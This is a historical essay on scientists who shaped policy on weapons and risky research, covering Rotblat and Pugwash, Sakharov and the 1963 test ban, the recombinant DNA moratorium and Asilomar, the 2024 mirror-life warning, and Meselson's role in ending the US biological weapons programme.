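By then Rotblat was a medical physicist in London. In March 1954 the American Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini was far more powerful than its designers had expected and dropped radioactive dust on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The crew fell ill and one man died. Rotblat went on BBC television to explain how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic one, and met the philosopher Bertrand Russell on the same programme.

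A few months later a Japanese scientist told Rotblat what was in the dust. Fusion produces little of that kind of fallout, so Rotblat inferred that most of the explosion's energy had come from splitting uranium. The bomb must have worked in three steps: an atomic bomb set off fusion, the fusion released neutrons, and the neutrons split more uranium around it. Such a bomb could be made very large and would spread enormous amounts of fallout. Rotblat published this despite official opposition. Brown notes that he used no inside knowledge, but that the British government worried the Americans would see the report as another security breach by a former Manhattan Project physicist. It came out just as the Cabinet was secretly deciding to build hydrogen bombs, and the Cabinet went ahead.

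In July 1955 Russell released a manifesto that asked scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and discuss the danger. Albert Einstein had endorsed it shortly before he died, and Rotblat signed it and helped Russell answer the press. The first meeting took place in 1957 in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash, which gave the later conferences their name. Rotblat became their first secretary general.

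Unlike the scientists' lobby of 1945, Pugwash met in private, and its members spoke as individuals and reported informally to officials at home. Soviet participants needed their government's permission to attend, which made Western critics suspect propaganda but also meant that some of these participants could carry ideas back to people in power. *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), Times Higher Education's review of Brown's biography of Rotblat, called Pugwash "sometimes poorly led" but counted Rotblat among the few scientists who had influenced what governments did about disarmament.

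### Sakharov turns against testing

Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948 and believed the world would be safer if both sides had the weapon. After a successful test in November 1955, he proposed a toast to bombs that would always explode over test sites and never over cities. The marshal in charge answered with a crude joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should make the weapon and leave others to decide how to use it.

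Sakharov's first public objection to nuclear testing was a calculation of how many people it would harm. A nuclear explosion releases neutrons, and nitrogen in the air absorbs some of them and turns into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that enters plants, animals and people. Carbon-14 takes about 5,600 years to lose half its radioactivity. Each person receives only a tiny dose, but Sakharov assumed that risk is proportional to dose, however small. A one-in-a-million chance of serious illness would mean 3,000 cases among three billion people, and later generations continue to receive doses for thousands of years. Sakharov and the American chemist Linus Pauling both estimated that the tests would eventually cause millions of cases of serious harm.

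Pauling, who had not worked on the bomb, could campaign in the open. In 1957 he and his allies collected 11,000 scientists' signatures against atmospheric testing, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned him and asked whether Communists had helped. Sakharov, by contrast, had to persuade his superiors. At a 1961 meeting between Nikita Khrushchev and the leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme, he argued that most of the large tests planned for that year were unnecessary. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

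Sakharov kept working. That October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever, which he had helped to design. Because of this work, one reader of von Hippel's article objected to honouring him and described his later career as a search for absolution. Sakharov broke publicly with the Soviet authorities only in 1968, when his essay calling for cooperation with the West circulated in secret and then appeared abroad. The authorities barred him from weapons work. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975.

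### Who brought about the 1963 test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Sakharov thought he had helped. He recalled in his memoirs that a colleague, Viktor Adamsky, reminded him in 1962 of an old Western proposal to leave underground tests out of a ban. Negotiations for a complete ban had stalled because the Soviet Union would not admit as many inspectors as the Americans wanted, and without inspectors an underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake. Tests in the air were much easier to detect from abroad. Sakharov took the idea to the minister in charge of the weapons programme, who later told him that people at the top were interested.

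The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the broader case for scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He used Soviet archives and interviews to study disputes over nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He argues that scientists who met across the Cold War divide brought Soviet leaders ideas and technical evidence that the leaders' own bureaucracies would not have supplied. Very few people could reach a Soviet leader, but those who did could have a large effect because he did not need to win over a legislature. In the United States almost anyone could speak, but a proposal needed many supporters.

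At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic earthquake detectors to reduce the number of inspections. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. This is Pugwash's best-documented contribution, and strong evidence that its ideas reached the Soviet leadership. But the detectors were meant for a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed instead required neither detectors nor inspectors.

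Scholars who explain arms control by power and interest point to other causes. Both superpowers had just finished large series of tests and had less to gain from further atmospheric tests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would hinder China's efforts to build a bomb, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg sees the treaty as part of a wider settlement in which West Germany would go without nuclear weapons. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make a similar objection to accounts that credit new ideas with ending the Cold War. In their view, Soviet leaders became receptive to such ideas when economic decline made the old policies too expensive. Evangelista can reply that wanting to cut costs does not determine which agreement a leader will sign. That reply is weaker for 1963, because the agreement was already available. Eisenhower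 had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959, and the Americans and British had proposed a draft treaty in August 1962.

Sakharov's claim also passes the hoop test, since he spoke before Khrushchev accepted the partial ban in July 1963. But it rests largely on his memory of what a minister told him, and Khrushchev had already dismissed his advice once. Sakharov and Pugwash may have raised the chance of a partial ban by the end of 1963 from, say, 55 per cent to 60 per cent.

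The public campaign against fallout probably mattered more. Volunteers in St Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth, and researchers could easily measure the strontium-90 in them. The tests produced this substance, and the body takes it up like calcium. Findings like this gave politicians a reason to ban tests in the air even if they could not ban all tests. Some bomb scientists took part in the campaign, including Ralph Lapp, who had signed Szilárd's petition and later wrote a book about the Lucky Dragon. But most of the campaigners had never worked on a weapon, and the press would have covered the boat's sick fishermen without any of them.

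The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China kept testing in the air for years. It did not slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

There is better evidence that Pugwash contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders at first saw no reason to restrict a purely defensive weapon. At Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, scientists argued that an enemy could defeat such defences with cheap decoys and would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Shortly before his death in 1972, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, drafted a report crediting these discussions with helping to bring about the treaty. He was not neutral, because he had helped to organise them, but he was writing for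 colleagues in Moscow who could have contradicted him.

In the United States, two government advisers, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, published the argument about decoys in *Scientific American* in 1968. Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. Congress took notice largely because the Pentagon planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, which infuriated residents. The Senate then came within one vote of refusing to pay for the first two sites, and President Nixon's administration decided to bargain the system away. The suburban protests alone might only have moved the interceptors elsewhere, which the administration tried first. Bethe and Garwin gave senators a reason to doubt that the system would work anywhere.

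## A voluntary pause on recombinant DNA

The physicists who advised against the hydrogen bomb could not stop it because the government owned the programme. Biologists in the 1970s, by contrast, ran their own laboratories and chose their own experiments, so when some of them began to worry about splicing genes, they could stop that work themselves and ask everyone else to do the same.

### What Berg planned to do

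Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher has assembled from different sources, often different species. Certain enzymes cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. Some make a staggered cut that leaves a few unpaired letters at each end, and these ends stick to any others that the same enzyme has cut. Frog DNA can therefore join to bacterial DNA if the same enzyme has cut both, and a second enzyme seals the gap. Researchers often insert the foreign DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own, so the foreign DNA multiplies as the bacterium does.

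Researchers usually used the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which grows easily and had been studied for decades. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* suggests that it was the best-understood species in the world, humans included. But some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use the monkey virus SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells, to study how those cells control genes. SV40 causes tumours in newborn hamsters and can make human cells in a dish grow like cancer cells. It had also contaminated early polio vaccines, without obvious harm to the people who received them. Berg's team planned to join SV40 DNA to some *E. coli* genes and to DNA from lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. The lambda segment could copy itself inside *E. coli*,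 so the team could also put the hybrid DNA into bacteria to make more of it.

Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, described the plan that June at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object that a bacterium suited to the human gut would be carrying the genes of a tumour virus, and might spread them from person to person if it escaped. Berg was annoyed at first, but after consulting colleagues he found he could not show the risk was zero. He also lectured on the work that summer in Erice, Sicily. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people there sat up until midnight drinking beer and arguing about the hazards.

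Berg's team made the hybrid DNA in a test tube and published the work in 1972, but he put off inserting it into *E. coli*. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the dispute, incorrectly states that the team put the virus into the bacteria.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, had a much simpler method, which many laboratories could copy. Boyer described it in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual research meeting. The participants voted 78 to 20 to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the hazards, but only 48 to 42 to make the letter public. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published it in *Science* that September.

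The academy asked Berg to lead the study. In April 1974 he met a handful of colleagues at MIT, among them James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published the result that July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The eleven signers asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, as Berg had planned. The signers asked only for caution with other animal DNA.

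The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that they might be delaying worthwhile research. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to appoint a committee that would study the hazards and write guidelines. An international meeting early in 1975 would decide what to do next.

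Boyer and Cohen were among the signers, although *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that they were not on the committee planning that meeting. They agreed to hold back some uses of a method they had just invented. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the pause and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The nearest precedent, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, was in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. But the physicists continued their research while keeping the results secret.

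The biologists asked for little, which helped. Berg later stressed, in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, that they had asked for a pause on certain experiments, not a general halt. The meeting was also only seven months away, and few laboratories could yet do the work. Biologists who agreed with the letter could comply on their own, but the AI employees who asked in 2026 for a way to slow down did not control their companies' training runs.

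### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Most wanted to resume work, so they argued mainly about what conditions to set. The British biologist Sydney Brenner pressed them to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Watson had changed his mind since signing the letter and wanted to end the pause without elaborate rules.

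In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes (2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who called the meeting "incredibly messy and human." By his account, the participants began to settle on guidelines only after the lawyers asked who would be liable for a leak. Berg and the other organisers then drafted a statement overnight, and the participants approved it the next morning with few votes against.

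*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises the statement's two principles: scientists should make containment part of an experiment's design, and the containment's effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants defined four levels of physical containment and agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda.

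### How the rules matched containment to risk

In October 1974, the NIH had set up the committee that Berg's group requested, and its members first met the day after Asilomar. The committee drafted guidelines in July 1975. Nearly fifty biologists complained that the draft was weaker than the Asilomar statement, and the committee produced a stricter one that December. The NIH issued the final guidelines on 23 June 1976.

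The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where researchers worked carefully, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks where they worked through gloves built into closed cabinets and showered before leaving. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 used a disabled strain, and no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 used a disabled strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed in tests on animals or people.

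If a laboratory let out one bacterium in a million and one escaped bacterium in 100 million could pass on its foreign DNA, the chance that any one bacterium would do both would be one in 100 trillion, assuming the two barriers failed independently. That figure is of little use for judging a large spill. A litre of culture holds at least ten billion bacteria, so if all of it escaped, perhaps a hundred could still pass on the DNA. The guidelines therefore generally banned growing more than ten litres of bacteria carrying potentially harmful recombinant DNA.

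How much containment an experiment needed depended on the source of the DNA. The committee reasoned that the more closely a species is related to humans, the more likely its DNA is to contain a virus that can infect them. These were the basic requirements for putting unsorted fragments of a species' DNA into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Most plants and invertebrates | P2 with EK1 |
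| Fish, amphibians and reptiles | P2 with EK2 |
| Birds and mammals other than primates | P3 with EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |

The committee had little data on how dangerous any of these combinations was, so the ranking was largely informed guesswork, but it still changed what researchers did. In 1978 Walter Gilbert of Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which required P4 containment, so he took his team to Porton Down, the British military research centre. After weeks in the sealed laboratory, they found they had cloned rat insulin by mistake.

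But the NIH could punish violations only by withdrawing its money. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines at all.

### Berg's critics and Watson's reversal

Most of the signers were satisfied and went back to work under the rules. Some also had a growing financial interest in the technique. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. That financial interest is a reason to be careful with what they said later about safety, but less of a reason to doubt the letter, since nobody was forcing them to delay research in their own field.

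Several eminent biologists thought the guidelines were far too permissive. One was Erwin Chargaff of Columbia University, who had discovered regularities in the composition of DNA that helped Watson and Crick work out its structure. In a letter to *Science* in June 1976, he wrote that people can stop splitting the atom but cannot recall a new form of life. He thought it reckless to do the experiments in a bacterium that lives in people. Chargaff was an insider in DNA research, though he had not spliced genes himself.

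Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, had welcomed genetic engineering in the 1960s. He came to believe that evolution had kept the genes of bacteria and higher organisms apart, and he feared that mixing them could produce unforeseen diseases. No one could estimate such a risk, so he doubted that the NIH could set containment levels to match it. He wanted the government to confine the work to a few isolated high-security sites.

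Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, objected more to who was in charge. The NIH both funded and policed the research, and most of its advisers were scientists with an interest in the work continuing. Laboratory staff and neighbours would bear much of the risk but had little say. Sinsheimer's proposal would have meant fewer experiments, while King's criticism could lead to the same experiments under a different regulator.

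Watson moved the other way, and by 1977 he was publicly calling the moratorium a mistake. He argued that there was no evidence that recombinant DNA was dangerous, and that biologists already worked with viruses and bacteria known to cause disease under far fewer rules. He also directed Cold Spring Harbor, where researchers studied tumour viruses and the rules were a daily nuisance. His argument was reasonable, but he could have made most of it when he signed the call for the moratorium in 1974, since Berg and his colleagues said openly then that no risk had been demonstrated.

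### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in an old biology building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two of its biologists, Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, took their objections to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who already distrusted the university. Vellucci held a packed public hearing on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. In July 1976 the city council asked Harvard and MIT to suspend P3 and P4 experiments for three months, and it later extended the halt.

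The city appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a structural engineer and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught policy at Tufts University. For several months they heard scientists on both sides, including King, and they staged a mock trial. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, such as monitoring laboratory workers' health. The council adopted the recommendation as an ordinance in February. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance bound everyone in the city, including companies.

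The scientists who objected in Cambridge won a delay of about seven months and a rule that applied more widely, but they did not stop the research. They had a large effect on the delay, because without Hubbard and Wald the mayor might not have heard of the laboratory until it was running. The board also showed that people without scientific training could understand the dispute well enough to make rules for the research.

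Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to extend the federal rules to private companies. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have put an independent commission in charge of regulation. Many biologists at first expected a law and mainly wanted it to stop cities from writing their own, but they later organised against the stricter bills. At that year's Gordon Conference, where scientists had raised the alarm four years earlier, 137 scientists signed a letter warning Congress against overregulation. Atomic scientists had used similar lobbying in 1945 to get one bill replaced with another. In the biologists' case, Congress passed no law.

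Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, even by accident. Cohen reported that bacteria could join pieces of DNA from different species inside their own cells, which suggested that this already happened in nature. The result was weaker evidence than it sounded, because he had supplied the foreign DNA. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in the autumn, and neither chamber of Congress passed one.

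In 1979 NIH scientists published a direct test in which they had put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and given the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. Critics replied that some of the hybrid DNA had infected mice when the researchers injected it without the bacteria. The NIH had already relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. No known epidemic has come from this work.

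### A model, or a way to keep control

Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves, because researchers saw a possible danger before anyone had been hurt, paused their work, and designed rules that could be loosened as evidence came in. Krimsky disputed this in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), his history of the controversy. He argued that the organisers had turned a broad public question about genetic engineering into a technical one about laboratory leaks, which only scientists like themselves seemed qualified to answer.

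The historian Susan Wright went further in *Molecular Politics* (1994), which compares American and British policy. She studied records of the closed meetings where experts agreed that the hazards were small. In her account, they concentrated on whether the standard strain could start an epidemic, which they were confident it could not, and neglected less dramatic risks to laboratory workers. She attributes much of the later relaxation of the rules to competition between laboratories, companies and countries.

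The 1974 letter is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation, because hardly anyone outside biology was proposing any. Krimsky's criticism fits Asilomar better, and Wright's is strongest for 1977 and after, when the scientists had an industry as well as their independence to protect. But the scientists' interest in relaxing the rules does not show that the experiments were dangerous, and decades of safe use support the biologists' conclusion, even if they reached it too easily.

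The insiders probably had a very large effect on the first rules. In 1974 almost nobody else understood the technique well enough to ask for a rule, and within three months the NIH created the committee they had requested. The letters of 1973 and 1974 raised the chance of national guidelines by the end of 1976 from perhaps 15 per cent to perhaps 80 per cent. Even without the letters, regulators would probably have stepped in a few years later because of interest in genetically engineered insulin.

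### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024 another group of biologists called for restraint, this time over mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to be reversed at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

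Some of the people who gave the warning had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves. In 2019, about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ideas to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. McCarty and Moorhouse report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the foundation awarded $3 million for work towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota shared the grant. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that there had not been "an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room". Two chemists had warned in 1992 that ordinary life could not attack an escaped mirror organism, but nobody had followed this up.

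As in 1971, someone outside the project raised the alarm. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, studied the risk with money from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described it to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the specialists he consulted could find one. A larger group that included Adamala then spent months trying to prove the idea wrong. Glass said he began to feel ill as he realised that twenty years of his own work might be "setting the world up for this incredible catastrophe".

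Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explained their reasoning in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published with a 299-page technical report. Immune systems detect microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies in experiments. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could not digest much of the food around them, but they might live on nutrients that have no handedness, as common bacteria such as *E. coli* can. The researchers therefore could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread like an invasive species and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

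They rejected the compromise of 1976. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, a safeguard similar to the disabled *E. coli* that the NIH had required. But once such a bacterium existed, somebody could remove the safeguard with far less effort than building the bacterium had taken. The authors concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. They also wanted to prevent the creation of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on most research into individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as longer-lasting medicines.

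Some biologists are unconvinced that mirror bacteria would be disastrous. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Scientists who warn of the danger reply that engineers could give the bacteria the ability to digest ordinary sugar. Other critics note that some sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms, even on germs, and that the immune system recognises both. Testing the danger directly would require building the organism.

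### What followed by late 2026

Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. The replacement argument has little force here because only a few scientists had the goal and the skills, several of them had signed the warning, and nobody was waiting to take their places. Several American funders have also said they will not support such work, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Some of the research would probably have continued without the warning, since the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

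Governments and international bodies also took up the issue. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists an expert meeting that Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired in January 2025 and an endorsement from Germany's biosafety commission that September. UNESCO recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In February 2026 an American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly called for national and international frameworks, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a briefing in March. The British government has since promised to work on the risk, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

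These responses are less independent than they appear. Some of the scientists who raised the alarm co-founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit partly funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The fund supported the workshop behind the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). It also provides staff for a group that is drafting recommendations for governments, described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

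The warning has reached the political agenda and changed practice, but it has not yet produced a legally binding rule like the Cambridge ordinance. There may still be time for one, since RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the technology perhaps ten to thirty years away.

That distance also makes restraint easier. Berg and Cohen gave up experiments they could have done within weeks, while the mirror life researchers gave up a distant ambition and kept most of their current work. They will find it harder to decide whether to build mirror ribosomes, which would let a cell make its own mirror proteins. Adamala would stop before anyone builds one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop them to manufacture medicines.

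## Private advice and the end of the US biological weapons programme

Biologists who worried about gene splicing could stop their own experiments, but only the government could give up the US Army's biological weapons. A critic of the weapons had to get the public to demand this or persuade the few officials who could order it.

Theodor Rosebury, a bacteriologist at Columbia University, led research on airborne infection during the Second World War at Camp Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland. He then returned to university work, and in 1949 he published *Peace or Pestilence*, which warned the public about such weapons. He was a full defector, but his book had no visible effect on policy. The Korean War began a year later, and the weapons programme grew.

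Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, relied much more on private persuasion. The two men knew of each other's work. The Meselson CBW Archive, a Harvard collection on chemical and biological warfare, lists letters between them from January 1966, when Meselson was about to publish an article in the Pugwash proceedings.

### What Meselson saw at Fort Detrick

In the summer of 1963 Meselson took a temporary job at President Kennedy's new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He told the story at 94, in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. The agency assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. He had a top secret clearance, and the CIA told him that it had suspicions about other countries' programmes but knew little for certain. He went to Fort Detrick, as the camp was now called, to see the American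 programme.

A colonel showed him round. One building was about seven storeys high, and close up its windows turned out to be fake. The colonel said the Army made anthrax spores there, in a 10,000-gallon tank, because spores would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

Meselson thought the low cost of biological weapons was an excellent reason not to make them. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asked. The United States was one of the few countries that could afford weapons that would destroy a city. If germs could kill as many people for much less money, weaker states could threaten American cities, while the United States would gain almost nothing it did not already have. American research would also help show everyone else how to make such weapons. Even a president who cared only about American power should therefore want them not to exist.

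The argument's doubtful assumption is that other countries would hold back if the United States did. A poor country might want a cheap weapon whatever the Americans did. In a paper he later wrote for the White House, Meselson answered that an American renunciation would deprive weapons advocates abroad of their usual argument, that the other side was already making them. That is a reason to expect fewer programmes, but not an end to them. The United States would still risk little if others cheated, because it could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

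Meselson's clearance and his tour of the anthrax plant made him an insider, but he was not a defector because he had never worked on a weapon. The agency was paying him to think about arms control. His case is therefore good evidence about inside access but not about leaving weapons work.

### Six years without a decision

The subject soon reached senior officials, though mostly because West Germany's defence minister wanted the authority to use American chemical weapons stored on German soil. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1963), a memo to senior officials, confirms that an arrangement with the West Germans was under discussion that October. From November the agency was studying chemical and biological weapons at the request of the president's national security adviser, according to a letter in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological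 Warfare Policy*. Meselson wrote papers for the agency and talked to anyone who would see him, but the studies did not produce a policy.

He also helped to organise a petition. Kramer, in *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare*, reported that Meselson and three other scientists delivered it to the White House in February 1967. The signers, who included 17 Nobel Prize winners, asked President Johnson to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam and to declare that the United States would not be the first to use biological ones. Johnson did neither. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says the petition opposed any future development of biological warfare, but the petition did not ask for that much.

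After winning the 1968 election, Richard Nixon chose Henry Kissinger as his national security adviser. Kissinger had had an office next to Meselson's laboratory at Harvard, and the two used to eat lunch in the same kitchen. Soon after the appointment, they met by chance at Boston airport. By Meselson's account, Kissinger asked, "What should I do about your thing?", and Meselson offered to write some papers. Meselson also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and says that Kissinger passed it on to Nixon, who was impressed.

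Meselson may have come to remember the friendship as closer than it was. In November 1969, The New York Times called him Kissinger's close friend and neighbour. He wrote to Kissinger that he would be glad if it were true, but that he did not even know where in Cambridge Kissinger had lived.

### The review of 1969

The formal review began with Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, who asked on 30 April 1969 for an immediate study of the chemical and biological programmes. Kissinger ordered one four weeks later in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*. According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), Laird expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Criticism was already considerable. Thousands of sheep had died near the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after a nerve gas test in March 1968, and American troops were using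 tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

Meselson's ideas reached the government by several routes. Han Swyter, an analyst in Laird's department, spent an afternoon with him and wrote afterwards that Meselson's ideas "will help me complete the paper" (Swyter, 1969). In July Meselson and the chemist Paul Doty, who had got him the 1963 job, chaired a private conference on these weapons. One of Kissinger's aides, Michael Guhin, was on the list of participants. Joseph Slater, president of the Salk Institute, which co-sponsored the conference, reported the results to Kissinger. He wrote that biological weapons seemed to add nothing to the nuclear deterrent, and that a former ambassador to the United Nations had suggested giving them up unilaterally (Slater, 1969). Slater also enclosed Meselson's recent testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

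A panel of the president's science advisers also recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pressed the recommendation on Kissinger in October. By 17 November, the day before the National Security Council met to discuss the study, State Department officials were advising their secretary to support Laird. Laird wanted to keep only research for defence and to guard against technological surprise.

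Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. The United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill, and would destroy its stocks. It would keep chemical weapons for retaliation. Nixon also told reporters that he hoped the Senate would approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925 (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). The United States had signed this treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war but had never ratified it.

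### How much difference Meselson made

The best evidence for Meselson's influence is a White House note of his telephone call with Kissinger on the evening of the announcement. The note is in the same file as Slater's letter. Meselson asked whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, because it "showed the outside and inside communities working together". He added that they had done it quietly, which made it hard to mobilise objections.

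Kissinger had reasons to be polite. In the same conversation he complained that liberals never gave the White House credit, and he later sent Nixon a list of distinguished people who had praised the decision, including Meselson. He said he valued the paper for the political support it represented. The paper may not have contained Meselson's main argument. When Guhin briefed Kissinger on Meselson the following February, Guhin named only one paper from the review, "The U.S. and the Geneva Protocol", which dealt largely with a treaty that allowed countries to possess germ weapons. Wampler credits Meselson with giving Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited use, but he takes this from a later book.

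The evidence for Laird's influence is stronger. That summer he told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped together the chemical warfare and biological research programmes, according to a summary in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The first item in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which set out Nixon's decisions, abolished the term and replaced it with "The Chemical Warfare Program" and "The Biological Research Program". This match in wording is nearly conclusive evidence of Laird's influence. Separating the two programmes also made it easier to give up one and keep the other.

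The sheep deaths and the Vietnam War explain why the review took place better than they explain its result. The sheep died from nerve gas, which Nixon kept, and the protests over Vietnam concerned tear gas and herbicides, which he went on using. He may well have given up germ weapons because he could win credit for it without losing anything the Army needed in the war. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved it.

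It is harder to judge how little the military needed the weapons. Meselson recalled that Fort Detrick struggled to interest the armed services in them. A commander could not work out how many aircraft to send without knowing how many germs it took to infect a person. The Army did know this for tularemia, or rabbit fever, because it had infected Seventh-day Adventist volunteers who were willing to serve but not to kill, and then cured them with antibiotics. Even so, Meselson did not think the Air Force had bought the tularemia weapon.

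Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* instead judges that the programme had "finally reached fruition" when Nixon ended it. It lists seven agents that the Army had made in large volumes and loaded into bomblets, spray tanks and other munitions. The official inventory, however, included only 220 pounds of anthrax. Time's *Banning the Germs* reported that Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument" that America must match the Soviet Union. The weapons therefore had defenders, but the secretary of defense was not one of them.

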